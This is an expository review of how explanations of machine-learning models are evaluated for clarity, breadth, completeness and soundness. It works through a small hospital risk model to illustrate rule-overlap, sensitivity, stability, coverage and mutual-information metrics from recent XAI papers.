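# Measuring the clarity, breadth and completeness of machine-learning explanations

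## Explanations of models and the qualities to be measured

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to tell people why a trained model gives its outputs. A deep neural network computes its output using millions of learned numbers that nobody can read as reasons. A doctor who gets a risk score from such a model cannot see how the model produced it. Researchers have developed many methods for explaining outputs but have been slower to check whether the explanations are any good. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that evaluation largely came down to "you'll know it when you see it". Attempts to improve evaluation include formulas that score an explanation, experiments that test whether people can predict a model's outputs, and criteria from medicine and law.

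Researchers have not settled what counts as explaining. Doshi-Velez and Kim take it to mean presenting something to a human in understandable terms, but concede that nobody has a formal definition. Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, trace much of the confusion to differences between audiences. An explanation that is useful to one audience may be useless to another. In their example, a self-driving car runs into a wall to avoid a pedestrian. The developer wants to know how the software interpreted its inputs, the passenger wants to know that the swerve spared someone's life, and a court wants to know which rule led to the damage and who is responsible.

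Doshi-Velez and Kim say that a system needs no explanation if its mistakes have no serious consequences or if long use has shown that it works. They give postal-code sorting as an example. They say explanations are needed when people cannot write down everything they want from a model. A lender, for example, may want a loan model to be fair but be unable to express fairness as a formula, and so has to look at the model's reasons instead.

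### A model small enough to check by hand

Suppose a hospital model scores a patient's risk from three yes/no findings: age over 65 (A), fever (F) and low oxygen (O). Each letter stands for 1 if the patient has the finding and for 0 if not. The score is

risk = 0.10 + 0.10A + 0.20F + 0.20O + 0.30FO

and the model labels a patient "high" from 0.50 upwards. The last term multiplies fever by low oxygen, so it adds its 0.30 only for a patient who has both. Three findings allow eight kinds of patient.

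| Findings present | Risk | Label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | not high |
| Age | 0.20 | not high |
| Fever | 0.30 | not high |
| Low oxygen | 0.30 | not high |
| Age, fever | 0.40 | not high |
| Age, low oxygen | 0.40 | not high |
| Fever, low oxygen | 0.80 | high |
| All three | 0.90 | high |

Only patients with both fever and low oxygen are labelled "high". Age adds 0.10 to an older patient's score and never changes a label. Fever adds 0.20 when oxygen is normal and 0.50 when it is low. Simple explanations of the model start to go wrong here, because the effect of one finding depends on another. Anyone can check an explanation of this model against the table. Real models seldom allow such a check, which is the main reason measuring explanations is hard.

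### Three forms of explanation

Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, sort explanations by whether they consist of a model, a set of feature scores, or a set of examples. Later surveys adopted much of their vocabulary.

An explanation in the form of a model can be the original model, if people can read it. Rule lists, decision trees and regressions with few terms usually qualify, but a deep decision tree can be harder to read than a compact neural network. Markus and colleagues recall a readable model of pneumonia risk, built by Rich Caruana and colleagues, that had wrongly learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying. Because the model was readable, the researchers could see and correct the error. When nobody can read the original, researchers can train a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates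 it. For the hospital model, one surrogate is "high if fever and low oxygen, otherwise not high", which gives the right label for all eight kinds of patient but doesn't give their scores.

A feature attribution gives each input feature a score for its contribution to one output. One crude way to get these scores is to delete each finding in turn and see how far the risk falls. For the patient with all three findings, deleting age lowers the risk by 0.10, while deleting either fever or low oxygen lowers it by 0.50. SHAP, a widely used method, instead averages a feature's contribution over all combinations of the other features. Most methods that explain a finished model from the outside are attributions, but the line between attributions and surrogates is not always clear. LIME, also popular, fits a simple model around a single case, and people read feature scores off that model. Markus and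 colleagues count LIME as a surrogate and note that other surveys count it as an attribution.

Explanations by example show cases instead of rules or scores. A prototype is a typical case that stands for a class or a prediction. The patient with all three findings could be a prototype for "high". A counterfactual example is an altered input for which the model gives a different output. For instance, the same patient without the fever scores 0.40 and is no longer "high". Other methods pick out cases that the model handles badly, or training cases whose removal would change the model most. Markus and colleagues think counterfactual examples suit medicine because clinicians already use them with patients, for example when they say that a body mass index above 30 would make the patient obese.

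Each form can explain one output, which researchers call a local explanation, or the whole model, which they call a global one. The attribution above is local, since it concerns one patient. To make it global, one could average the effect of deleting each finding over all the patients who have it. With the eight kinds of patient equally common, the averages are 0.10 for age and 0.35 each for fever and low oxygen. The average for fever fits no individual patient, because deleting fever always lowers the output by either 0.20 or 0.50. Markus and colleagues say more generally that people can apply a global explanation to a single prediction, but it will be less accurate there than a local one. Doshi-Velez and Kim expect global explanations to matter most for science and for finding bias, and local ones for justifying a particular decision.

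### Clarity, breadth, parsimony, completeness and soundness

Markus and colleagues proposed four qualities of an explanation. Clarity and parsimony concern the human reader. An explanation is clear if it gives a single rationale and gives similar rationales for similar cases, and it is parsimonious if it is compact. Completeness and soundness concern the model, and together they make up faithfulness, which many papers call fidelity. An explanation is complete if it gives enough information to compute the output for any input, a definition taken from a user study by Todd Kulesza and colleagues. It is sound if it is true of the model.

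A year later, in *Evaluating the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations*, Zhou, Gandomi and colleagues (2021) kept the four qualities and added a fifth, breadth, which they call "broadness". They based this addition on Tania Lombrozo's psychological work on which explanations people consider good. They define broadness in half a sentence, as how generally applicable an explanation is.

In the hospital model, an explanation can have some of these qualities and lack others. "This patient is high because of low oxygen" is short and true, since the label would change if oxygen were normal, but it is badly incomplete, because a patient with low oxygen alone scores only 0.30. "High if fever and low oxygen" adds one condition and is complete for the labels, though not for the scores. Only the full formula is complete for the scores, and it has five terms, one of them a product. A statement that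 old age pushes patients into the "high" group would be as short as any of these, but unsound. The rule about fever and low oxygen is also broader than a remark about one patient's scores, because it applies to all eight kinds of patient.

Plausibility, or agreement with experts, is not on the list because it concerns the subject rather than the model. Gilpin and colleagues describe a heat map, an image that highlights the regions a model relied on, which marked the hospital's name on a cancer scan. No radiologist would accept a hospital's name as a sign of cancer, but the explanation was accurate and the fault lay in the model. A measure that rewarded plausibility would have given a low score to an explanation that exposed a serious error.

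Markus and colleagues presented their list as a proposal. They based it on influential papers from the previous five years rather than a systematic review, because the field's terms were too muddled for a focused search. Other papers divide the qualities differently. *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (2021), which starts from the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft, uses the same five names but treats soundness as separate from explainability and parsimony as a practical aid. *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (2022) compares fifteen surveys and finds four criteria that more than half of them describe as necessary: performance, appropriate trust, satisfaction with the explanation, and fidelity. Of these four, only fidelity has a counterpart in Markus and colleagues' list.

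Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) make the most thorough challenge in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on measuring explanations without human subjects. They call the definition of breadth vague and replace it with coverage, meaning whether a method can produce an explanation for every input or output. They split clarity in two, placing the requirement that an explanation be unambiguous under plausibility and making the requirement that similar cases get similar explanations a separate quality. They also merge completeness with soundness. They argue that a heat map showing one of several relevant regions is correct but incomplete, that one showing all of them plus some irrelevant regions is complete but partly incorrect, and that both misrepresent the model.

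The complaint about breadth is fair, since "generally applicable" could mean several things and Zhou and colleagues do not say which they mean. The proposal to merge the scores for incomplete and incorrect explanations is harder to accept. Dembinsky and colleagues are right that few measures separate the two faults cleanly, but a reader told only about low oxygen in the hospital model needs more information, while one told that age decides the label needs a correction. A single score would not show which fault an explanation had.

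### Which qualities had a measure

For each form of explanation, Markus and colleagues then asked whether it has each quality by definition, whether a general-purpose formula can measure the quality, or whether no measure exists. Their answers follow, slightly reworded.

| Form of explanation | Clarity | Parsimony | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable model, used directly | by definition* | measurable | by definition | by definition |
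| Surrogate, whole model | by definition* | measurable | by definition | measurable |
| Surrogate, one output | no measure | measurable | by definition | measurable |
| Attribution, whole model | by definition | by definition** | no measure | measurable |
| Attribution, one output | measurable | by definition** | no measure | measurable |
| Examples, whole model | by definition | by definition** | no measure | no measure |
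| Examples, one output | no measure | by definition** | no measure | no measure |

\* Unless the model can give several rationales for one case, as when its rules overlap.
\** If a human can understand the feature or the example.

Eight of the 28 cells have no measure. Four of those are in the completeness column, and five belong to explanations by example.

A readable model that serves as its own explanation is complete and sound because the explanation and the model are the same thing. One can measure the soundness of a surrogate by counting how often it gives the same output as the original model. The rule "high if fever" matches the original for six of the eight kinds of patient, or 75%, and "high if fever and low oxygen" matches it for all eight. To measure parsimony, one can count, for example, the rules, the conditions per rule, the levels in a tree, or the arithmetic steps needed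 to run the model on one input.

The marks given "by definition" are more questionable. A surrogate counts as complete because it always yields some output, so the rule "high if fever" counts as complete even though it is wrong for a quarter of the patients. Global explanations count as clear because they offer one rationale for the whole model. By that reasoning, the average of 0.35 for fever is perfectly clear, even though a reader could easily mistake it for the effect of fever in a given patient. Attributions count as parsimonious because they carry little information. This is true for three findings but seems doubtful for a model with several hundred.

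Markus and colleagues found two families of tests for the soundness of attributions and considered neither satisfactory. Empirical tests alter the input and measure how the model's performance drops, or use an artificial case in which the right answer is known. These tests cannot distinguish a failure of the attribution from a failure of the model. Axiomatic tests specify properties that any good attribution should have, but it is hard to decide which properties to require. For example, one such property is that two models that always give the same outputs should get the same attributions, even if they work differently inside. Another property on their list is that the scores of any group of features add up to the change in output when those features are removed. Other papers call this property "completeness", but Markus and colleagues classify it under soundness, so their completeness column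 is empty for attributions.

On completeness in their own sense, they say only that attributions explain a model partially and that they found no way to measure to what extent. The clarity measures they lacked were for local explanations, which can differ widely between similar cases. They knew of a continuity test for attributions, which checks whether nearly identical inputs with nearly identical outputs get nearly identical explanations, but of no clarity measure for local surrogates or local examples. They knew of no evaluation methods at all for explanations by example, perhaps because there were few methods of explaining by example and these had different aims.

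Zhou and colleagues revisited the question with a table of seventeen metrics, which filled the gaps unevenly: five were for surrogates and readable models, ten for attributions and two for examples.

Explanations by example gained the most, with two new measures. One scores how poorly the chosen examples represent the data, as a check on faithfulness, and the other scores how diverse they are. Two measures for attributions partly address breadth, the newly added quality. The better defined of these, effective complexity, is the smallest number of top-ranked features needed to reach a chosen level of performance. Zhou and colleagues regard an attribution with a low value as both simple and broad. The value can also be high, which undercuts the earlier claim that attributions are parsimonious by definition.

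Zhou and colleagues add little on how to measure clarity. They say the percentage of matching outputs between surrogate and model measures clarity as well as soundness, but a surrogate could match the model every time and still consist of overlapping rules that give a reader two reasons for one output. Markus and colleagues had used the same percentage for soundness alone. Zhou and colleagues name no measure of completeness in their discussion, and they end by asking for more work on clarity, breadth and completeness. Their table lists the most measures for the size of models and the soundness of attributions, which were already the easiest to measure.

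The number of metrics has grown a good deal since. Dembinsky and colleagues sort the metrics they found in 362 publications into 41 groups. Some of the additions are simple counts. DFKI, a German research centre for artificial intelligence, keeps an online catalogue of the metrics, in which the size of an explanation by example is the number of examples, and the size of a prose explanation is the number of words or sentences.

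### With users, with lay people, or with formulas

All the measures in the two tables are formulas that can be computed without human subjects. Doshi-Velez and Kim placed this kind of evaluation at the bottom of a three-level scale that most later surveys repeat.

At the top level, real users do the real task. To test a model meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors diagnose patients using its explanations, and the experimenter records whether they make fewer errors or notice more. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding comparison with how much explanations written by other humans help on the same task. This level gives the strongest evidence but is the most expensive, since it takes up the time of busy people. For the hospital model, clinicians would decide whom to admit, some with an explanation beside the score and some without.

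One level down, lay people do a simplified task that keeps the core of the real one. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, or predict the model's output from an explanation and an input (forward simulation). For example, someone who has read the rule about fever and low oxygen should be able to predict that the model will not label an elderly patient with fever and normal oxygen "high". Such experiments are cheaper and can include many more people. They test whether people understand an explanation, but not whether it would improve a decision on a ward.

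At the bottom level, evaluation uses a formula instead of people. The formula might count the conditions in a rule, which would give two for the rule about fever and low oxygen. Formulas are fast and repeatable, and Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend them where a method is still immature or where an experiment on people would be unethical. Their main requirement is that researchers have already shown, with human subjects, that the quantity in the formula matters. Presenting shorter rules as an improvement, for example, assumes that people understand them better. Zhou and colleagues also give formulas a limited role, that of narrowing down the explanations worth showing to participants in a user study.

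Asking people whether they like an explanation is an unreliable way to judge its quality. Gilpin and colleagues cite a 1978 experiment in which the psychologist Ellen Langer found that people accept an empty reason if it is phrased like a real one. Faithfulness is especially hard to judge by eye because, as Dembinsky and colleagues note, a person who sees a strange explanation cannot tell whether the explanation or the model is at fault.

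The levels therefore depend on one another, and Doshi-Velez and Kim listed the links between them as open problems. Researchers still had to establish which formulas can stand in for which real tasks, and which features of a real task a simplified version must keep. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested building a large table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns and measured performance in the cells. Researchers could use it to work out what tasks that need similar explanations have in common. They warned that the table would be expensive because every cell requires an experiment in a real application.

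Much of the field still evaluates explanations either without users or with them. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (2025) separates evaluations without users, which look at correctness and completeness, from evaluations with users, which look at satisfaction and whether people form an accurate picture of the system. Few studies combine the two. In health care, *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists three user studies that dealt with completeness or correctness, all about decision support. One measured both with its own metrics. In another, completeness came up in the analysis of interviews, and the third asked participants a closed question about it.

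## Clarity, or whether an explanation has one stable reading

The definition of clarity from Markus and colleagues makes two demands, a single rationale and similar rationales for similar cases, and either can hold without the other. Two patients who differ only in age may both match the same pair of contradictory rules, so that their explanations are alike but neither has a single reading. A feature attribution gives each patient one set of scores, but the scores may change completely between two patients who are nearly the same. Researchers therefore measure the two demands with different formulas. (Work on describing single neurons in words also has a score called "clarity", which measures something else.)

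### Rules that conflict and cases without a rule

Lakkaraju, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models*, built surrogates from if-then rules in no fixed order. People can read each such rule by itself, whereas a rule in an ordered list holds only if all the earlier ones have failed. But several unordered rules may apply to one case, or none may. Lakkaraju and colleagues measure what they call unambiguity with two counts over a dataset:

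rule overlap = the number of cases that satisfy both rules of a pair, added up over all pairs

cover = the number of cases that satisfy at least one rule

An unambiguous surrogate has a rule overlap of zero and covers every case.

Suppose someone explains the hospital model with the rules "high if fever" and "not high if oxygen is normal".

| Findings present | "High if fever" | "Not high if oxygen is normal" | Labels from the rules | Model's label |
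|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | applies | not high | not high |
| Age | | applies | not high | not high |
| Fever | applies | applies | both | not high |
| Age, fever | applies | applies | both | not high |
| Low oxygen | | | none | not high |
| Age, low oxygen | | | none | not high |
| Fever, low oxygen | applies | | high | high |
| All three | applies | | high | high |

The rules conflict on two of the eight patients and leave two uncovered, so rule overlap is 2 and cover is 6. (The formula as printed counts each pair of rules twice, which would make the overlap 4.)

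To give every case a label, Lakkaraju and colleagues add a tie-break and a default. Where several rules apply, they use the one that agrees with the model more often. The fever rule matches the model for two of its four patients and the oxygen rule for all four of its own, so the oxygen rule is used in both conflicts. Uncovered cases get the label that the model gives most of them, here "not high". With these additions, the surrogate matches the model for all eight patients (100%), but someone who sees only the two rules has no single answer for half of them.

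Both counts depend on the dataset. Data from a hospital where fever with normal oxygen is rare would show little overlap between the same two rules. The count also grows quickly when many rules apply to one case. For example, three rules on one patient make three overlapping pairs. *How do I fool you?* (2019), which also deals with rule-based surrogates, instead counts the extra rules that apply, in this case two. Neither version distinguishes rules that contradict each other from overlapping rules that give the same label, which may leave people unsure which reason counts but not what the answer is.

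Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, count only contradictions. For every pair of rules with different outputs, they use a logic solver to check whether any possible input satisfies both. The user can rule out impossible inputs, such as an unemployed person with a high salary. About 50% of these pairs conflicted in rule sets from Orange, a data-mining toolkit, and 99% in rule sets from Boomer. The high Boomer figure is expected, since Boomer lets many rules vote on each case to gain accuracy. These are percentages of rule pairs, so they are not comparable with counts of patients. The hospital rules would score 100% because they form a single pair, which conflicts.

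Siala and colleagues also proved that contradictions matter even when only one rule applies to a case. The features in a rule guarantee its output if no contradictory rule overlaps with it, but otherwise they may not. For the patient with fever and low oxygen, only "high if fever" applies, but fever alone doesn't guarantee the surrogate's label, because with normal oxygen the other rule would also apply and win the tie. Decision trees avoid this problem because each case follows exactly one path.

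The same method can check explanations of single outputs. Anchors, a widely used explainer, gives each case a rule that is meant to be sufficient for the model's output. Siala and colleagues collected these rules for three datasets and four kinds of model and searched them for contradictions. The share of conflicting pairs ran from 0.25%, for a random forest predicting reoffending, to 9.4%, for a logistic regression predicting bad loans. For a neural network predicting income, the share was 3.6%, or 3,212 conflicting pairs among 597 rules. Markus and colleagues could not find a clarity measure for local surrogates in 2020, and this share provides one. It is a strict measure, because a pair counts as conflicting even if no real person satisfies both rules.

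### Attributions of neighbouring cases

For attributions, researchers ask how much the scores change when the input changes a little. Write e(x) for the list of scores that case x receives, and x′ for another case. Grégoire Montavon and colleagues proposed explanation continuity, David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola the local Lipschitz estimate, and Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues maximum sensitivity:

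continuity = the largest value of ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖₂ over all pairs of different inputs

local Lipschitz estimate at x = the largest value of ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖₂ / ‖x − x′‖₂ over all x′ within a distance ε of x

maximum sensitivity at x = the largest value of ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ over all x′ within a distance r of x

The bars with a 1 add up the absolute differences, and those with a 2 give the straight-line distance. Lower is better for all three measures. Continuity gives one number for the whole explainer, while the other two give a number for each case. Maximum sensitivity doesn't divide by the distance between the inputs, so it usually rises with the radius. Average sensitivity, often used alongside it, takes the mean change instead of the largest.

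For the hospital model, we can use the crude attribution that deletes each finding in turn, and count patients as neighbours if they differ in one finding. The patient with all three findings gets scores of 0.10 for age, 0.50 for fever and 0.50 for low oxygen. Without the fever, the scores are 0.10, 0 and 0.20. The straight-line distance between the two lists is √(0.50² + 0.30²), or 0.58. Removing low oxygen also gives 0.58, and removing age gives 0.10, so maximum sensitivity is 0.58 and average sensitivity is 0.42. The local Lipschitz estimate is also 0.58, because these neighbours are at a distance of 1. If neighbours may differ in two findings, maximum sensitivity rises to 0.71, but the Lipschitz estimate stays at 0.58.

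Using these formulas requires choosing a distance, a radius and a way of sampling neighbours. Distance depends on units, so recording age in months instead of years changes which patients are close. A radius that is too small may contain no real cases. With continuous features, nobody can check every neighbour, so software samples some at random and reports the largest change it finds, which may be smaller than the true maximum. The scale of the scores also matters, because doubling all of an explainer's scores doubles its sensitivity without making it less clear.

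In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) normalised the numerical features, then drew 20 altered copies of each case, with changes between 0.01 and 0.05. Changes of that size suit a normalised blood pressure but not a yes/no finding such as fever, which is either present or absent. On average, more than a third of the features in their datasets were categorical.

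### Perfect scores for useless explanations

An explainer that ignores its input gets a perfect score on continuity, the Lipschitz estimate and maximum sensitivity. For example, if it gives every patient the hospital model's global averages, its explanations never change, so all three measures are zero, even though the average of 0.35 for fever fits no individual patient.

A truthful explanation, however, scores badly if the model changes abruptly. The deletion scores above are exact, and they jump by 0.58 because the model has a combined term for fever and low oxygen. An explanation that stayed steady across that jump would be misleading. For a patient with no findings, the same explainer has a maximum sensitivity of only 0.20, because a single finding can't trigger the combined term. The difference between 0.20 and 0.58 is counted against the explanation even though it comes from the model.

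One fix is to compare only neighbours with similar outputs, as in the continuity test that Markus and colleagues described. The patient with all three findings scores 0.90 and the patient without the age finding 0.80, while the other two neighbours score 0.40. Counting only the neighbour at 0.80 lowers maximum sensitivity from 0.58 to 0.10. This removes the penalty for an abrupt model, but the constant explanation still scores zero, so a stability score also needs a test of soundness.

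Pereira and colleagues' results show why. They tested LIME, Kernel SHAP (a version of SHAP that works with any model) and feature ablation, which replaces one feature at a time with its average, on 32 tabular datasets and three kinds of model. They grouped the results by the model's accuracy, measured as an F1-score, and by whether all the models had got a case right or all had got it wrong. LIME's mean average sensitivity was between 0.12 and 0.45 in these groups, and Kernel SHAP's was between 0.89 and 1.46. LIME was therefore far more stable by this measure, and a user who chose an explainer by stability alone would have picked it. But on a faithfulness test, which checks whether changing highly scored features changes the output, LIME did worse than Kernel SHAP in 19 of the 20 groups. In several groups its result was about zero, meaning that the scores it gave to features had almost nothing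 to do with the model's response.

Feature ablation was often as stable as LIME on average but had the worst extremes. Its maximum sensitivity reached 72.6 in a group whose mean was 12.8. Explanations were about as stable for cases that every model got wrong as for cases that every model got right, so stability did little to indicate whether a prediction was correct.

Kernel SHAP and LIME both rely on random samples, 200 per explanation in this benchmark, so part of their measured sensitivity may be noise from the explainer, which the benchmark doesn't separate out. For the most accurate models, on correctly predicted cases, LIME's average sensitivity had a mean of 0.374, but its maximum sensitivity had a mean of 0.344. A maximum can't be smaller than the average of the same numbers, so the two measures must have used different samples or settings.

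### Repeated runs and retrained models

Stability over runs isolates the explainer's own noise. It is the average distance between the lists of scores from several runs of the explainer on the same model and input. The deletion method has no random step, so its scores for a given patient never vary between runs, even though they differ by 0.58 between neighbouring patients. An explainer that relies on sampling can give the same patient different scores on each run. More samples usually fix this, but they can't remove differences between neighbouring patients' scores that come from abrupt changes in the model.

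In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) present a system that withholds a prediction when its explanation looks poor, based on stability, faithfulness and examples of human ratings. They describe stability in terms of how far an explainer can give different, possibly conflicting, explanations for one prediction. In tests with simulated ratings, the system did better than systems that use only the prediction or the input. Part of that success came from the test design, because the researchers had labelled the 10% least stable explanations as poor and also gave the system the stability scores.

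Retraining a model can also change its explanations. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, compared this effect with noise from the explainer, using a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, which form 435 pairs. They counted a pair as unstable if its order of importance changed in more than 10% of comparisons. They first ran Kernel SHAP 20 times on one fixed neural network, each time with a new random sample of background cases. With 50 background cases, 11% of the pairs were unstable, and with 200, 4% were. When they trained 20 networks from different random starts, 87% of the pairs were unstable.

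Some of the instability in such experiments comes from the evaluation itself. With XGBoost, a method that builds a model from many decision trees, 37% of the pairs were unstable when each model had its own test patients. The share fell to 23% when all models had the same test patients. Retraining still accounted for most of the changes, and taking more samples in the explainer can't remove them.

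### Why rankings of correlated features cannot stay fixed

Caraker and colleagues proved that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated with one another. The theorem concerns global importance, such as the average size of a feature's SHAP scores over many cases. It deals only with the order of features, unlike the impossibility theorems of 2022, which concern attributions that add up to the prediction. Its three terms have narrow definitions:

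- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places one feature above another whenever the model's attribution scores do.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure can produce.
- It is complete if it places one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties.

"Complete" here has nothing to do with how much of the model's behaviour an explanation accounts for.

The proof needs one assumption, which Caraker and colleagues call the Rashomon property: for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce one model that scores the first higher and another that scores the second higher. Suppose that fever and low oxygen nearly always occur together in the hospital's records. Training might then produce either of these models:

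risk = 0.10 + 0.10A + 0.25F + 0.15O + 0.30FO

risk = 0.10 + 0.10A + 0.15F + 0.25O + 0.30FO

The two models give the same label to all eight kinds of patient, but fever matters more in one model and low oxygen in the other. Their scores differ only for patients with exactly one of these two findings, who are rare in the records.

A complete ranking has to put one finding first, say fever. A stable ranking must then put fever first for both models, but a ranking faithful to the second model must put low oxygen first. A ranking therefore cannot be complete, stable and faithful at once. The same argument works for any pair with the Rashomon property, whatever the attribution method. Caraker and colleagues also verified the proof in Lean, a proof-checking program.

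Collinearity matters only because it tends to produce the Rashomon property. Caraker and colleagues argue that it must do this when the two features play interchangeable roles in the data and training is random and favours neither, though they describe one step of that argument as informal. Correlation alone isn't enough. In the breast cancer data, two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 had a flip rate of 48%, close to chance. Another pair with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance had a flip rate of 2%. In data from Lending Club, a loan company, none of the three correlated pairs was unstable. The theorem also doesn't apply to a training procedure without randomness until someone changes the data or settings.

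Another gap is that the definition of "faithful" does not require the attribution scores to be true of the model. The constant explanation, which gives every model the same fixed scores, would never reverse a pair, and its ranking could satisfy all three conditions.

### Ties, averages and other ways out

Caraker and colleagues prefer to give up completeness. They train many models, average the attributions and report two features as tied when the average difference between their scores, divided by its standard error, is below 1.96. Keeping the flip rate at or below 5% takes about 2.71σ²/Δ² models, where Δ is the true difference in average importance and σ is the standard deviation of that difference across models. They recommend at least 25 models, which increases the compute needed for training accordingly.

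Even 25 models can be too few. For the two measures of tumour size, averaging 25 models only lowered the flip rate from 45% to 30%. Averaging 50 lowered it to zero, but the researchers had trained only 50 models, so that average had little room to vary. Their own formula puts the number needed at about 120.

Giving up stability is reasonable when people want to know about one particular model. Someone looking for a fault in the hospital's current model needs that model's own ranking, even if next year's version would reverse it. Giving up faithfulness to individual models gains nothing new, because a fixed order for two interchangeable features contradicts half of the models, and the fairest single answer is again a tie. Caraker and colleagues note that their classification of methods does not cover probabilities and confidence intervals, so a hospital could report that fever comes first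 in 52% of retrained models. This report would be stable and would not force a choice between the features.

Removing redundant features also avoids the conflict but changes the model. Switching to a version of SHAP that accounts for correlations doesn't help if the features have equal effects. If the effects differ enough, the order becomes stable, but Caraker and colleagues' results are inconsistent about how large the difference must be. At a correlation of 0.9 and a difference in effect of 0.2, one of their experiments gives a flip rate of 48% and another gives zero.

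To see how common the problem is, they trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets. In 52 of them, or 68%, at least one correlated pair came out in its less common order in more than 10% of the models. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for larger ones. A dataset counts if it has even one unstable pair, so datasets with many features have many more chances to be counted.

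Caraker and colleagues call 68% a lower bound because 20 models will miss many pairs near the 10% line. But testing so few models can also put pairs over the line when their true rate is below it. By their calculation, a pair with a true rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of crossing the line, and a large dataset may contain hundreds of such pairs. The survey shows that unstable rankings are common in tabular data, but the exact share is uncertain and could be below 68%.

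The instability can affect the reasons individuals receive. In a simulated lending system with five correlated kinds of income, Caraker and colleagues trained 25 models and compared each model's main reason for refusing a loan. For 43% of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the reason depended on which model the lender used, most often switching between salary and bonus. Averaging the attributions made the main reasons stable, with kinds of income tied in 12% of cases.

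## Breadth, or how many cases an explanation covers

Breadth is how many cases an explanation covers. It matters because people usually want to apply an explanation to other cases, and an explanation can have a single, stable reading and still apply to only one patient. In the hospital model, "High because of age, fever and low oxygen" is true of one patient, but it leaves open whether a younger patient with the same fever and low oxygen would also be rated high. "High if fever and low oxygen" covers both patients because it applies at any age.

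The idea that breadth is a virtue comes from psychology and philosophy. *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, 2020) cites Tania Lombrozo's studies as showing that people generally consider an explanation good if it is simple and broad. The philosophers Petri Ylikoski and Jaakko Kuorikoski divide the power of an explanation into several dimensions, including how easily people grasp it, how detailed it is, how little it depends on unimportant details, and how widely it applies. They assess each dimension by the questions the explanation lets people answer about what would have happened in other circumstances. The dimensions often conflict, since adding detail to an explanation tends to narrow the range of cases it covers.

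Philosophers agree less on what generality is. In *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, Hitchcock and Woodward contrast Newton's explanation of the tides, which they call deep, with the shallow explanation that a car accelerated because the driver pressed the pedal. They complain that hardly anyone had explained the difference systematically. Clarke, in *The Explanatory Virtue of Abstracting Away from Idiosyncratic and Messy Detail*, argues that philosophers who praise abstract explanations have four different kinds of abstractness in mind.

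Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez point out that Lombrozo, Ylikoski and Kuorikoski all assume the explanations they compare are true. This assumption is a bigger obstacle to borrowing the idea for machine learning, because explanations of models are often approximations, and a false explanation does more harm the more cases people apply it to.

### Coverage and precision of a rule

For explanations in the form of rules, the usual measure of breadth is coverage, which researchers pair with precision. Both are standard in work on Anchors, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2018:

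coverage = the probability that a randomly chosen case satisfies the rule

precision = the probability that a case satisfying the rule gets the same label as the case being explained

Coverage here is a property of a single rule. It differs from the "cover" of a whole surrogate, and from Dembinsky and colleagues' "coverage", which refers to whether a method can produce an explanation at all.

Take the patient with all three findings, whom the hospital model labels "high", and let the eight kinds of patient be equally likely.

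| Conditions in the rule | Patients who satisfy it | Coverage | Of these, "high" | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 100% | 2 | 25% |
| Fever | 4 | 50% | 2 | 50% |
| Fever, low oxygen | 2 | 25% | 2 | 100% |
| Age, fever, low oxygen | 1 | 12.5% | 1 | 100% |

Each added condition halves the coverage. Adding low oxygen to the fever rule is worth the loss because it doubles precision, but then adding age doesn't raise precision any further. A user can choose a rule by setting a minimum precision and taking the broadest rule that meets it. For any minimum above 50%, that is the rule with fever and low oxygen.

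A rule that is always right cannot cover more cases than the number that have its label. Only 25% of the patients are "high", so the rule about fever and low oxygen is as broad as a correct rule for "high" can be. "Not high if oxygen is normal" is also always right and covers 50% of patients, but it leaves out a third of those who are "not high". Comparing the two rules by coverage alone would favour the rule for the more common label.

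Coverage also depends on the population, so a coverage figure means little unless the population is stated. If one patient in ten on a general ward has both fever and low oxygen, the rule covers 10% of that ward. On a respiratory ward where six in ten have both, the same rule covers 60%. Precision can also change with the population. The precision of "high if fever" is the share of feverish patients who also have low oxygen, so it would rise from 50% to 90% in a hospital where nine in ten of them do. Only a rule without exceptions has the same precision in every population.

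### Information kept by the features

Many explanations don't use a model's raw inputs. They group pixels into patches, or ages into "over 65" and "65 or under", and explain the output in those terms. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez call this step the feature extractor and measure it separately from the explanation built on top of it. Their measure is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. With X for the original input, Z for the features after extraction and Y for the label or output, they compute two values:

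I(X, Z) = the information that the features keep about the original input

I(Z, Y) = the information that the features keep about the output

A low I(X, Z) means many different inputs look the same after extraction, so an explanation in terms of those features is simpler and applies to more inputs. A high I(Z, Y) means the features still allow a faithful explanation. Z can't contain more information about the output Y than X does, and discarding too much of X also discards information about Y.

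In the hospital model, all eight patients are equally likely, so identifying one takes three bits of information, one for each yes/no finding. The label carries only 0.81 bits because "high" is rarer than "not high".

| Features kept | I(X, Z) in bits | I(Z, Y) in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Age, fever, low oxygen | 3.00 | 0.81 |
| Fever, low oxygen | 2.00 | 0.81 |
| Fever | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Age | 1.00 | 0 |
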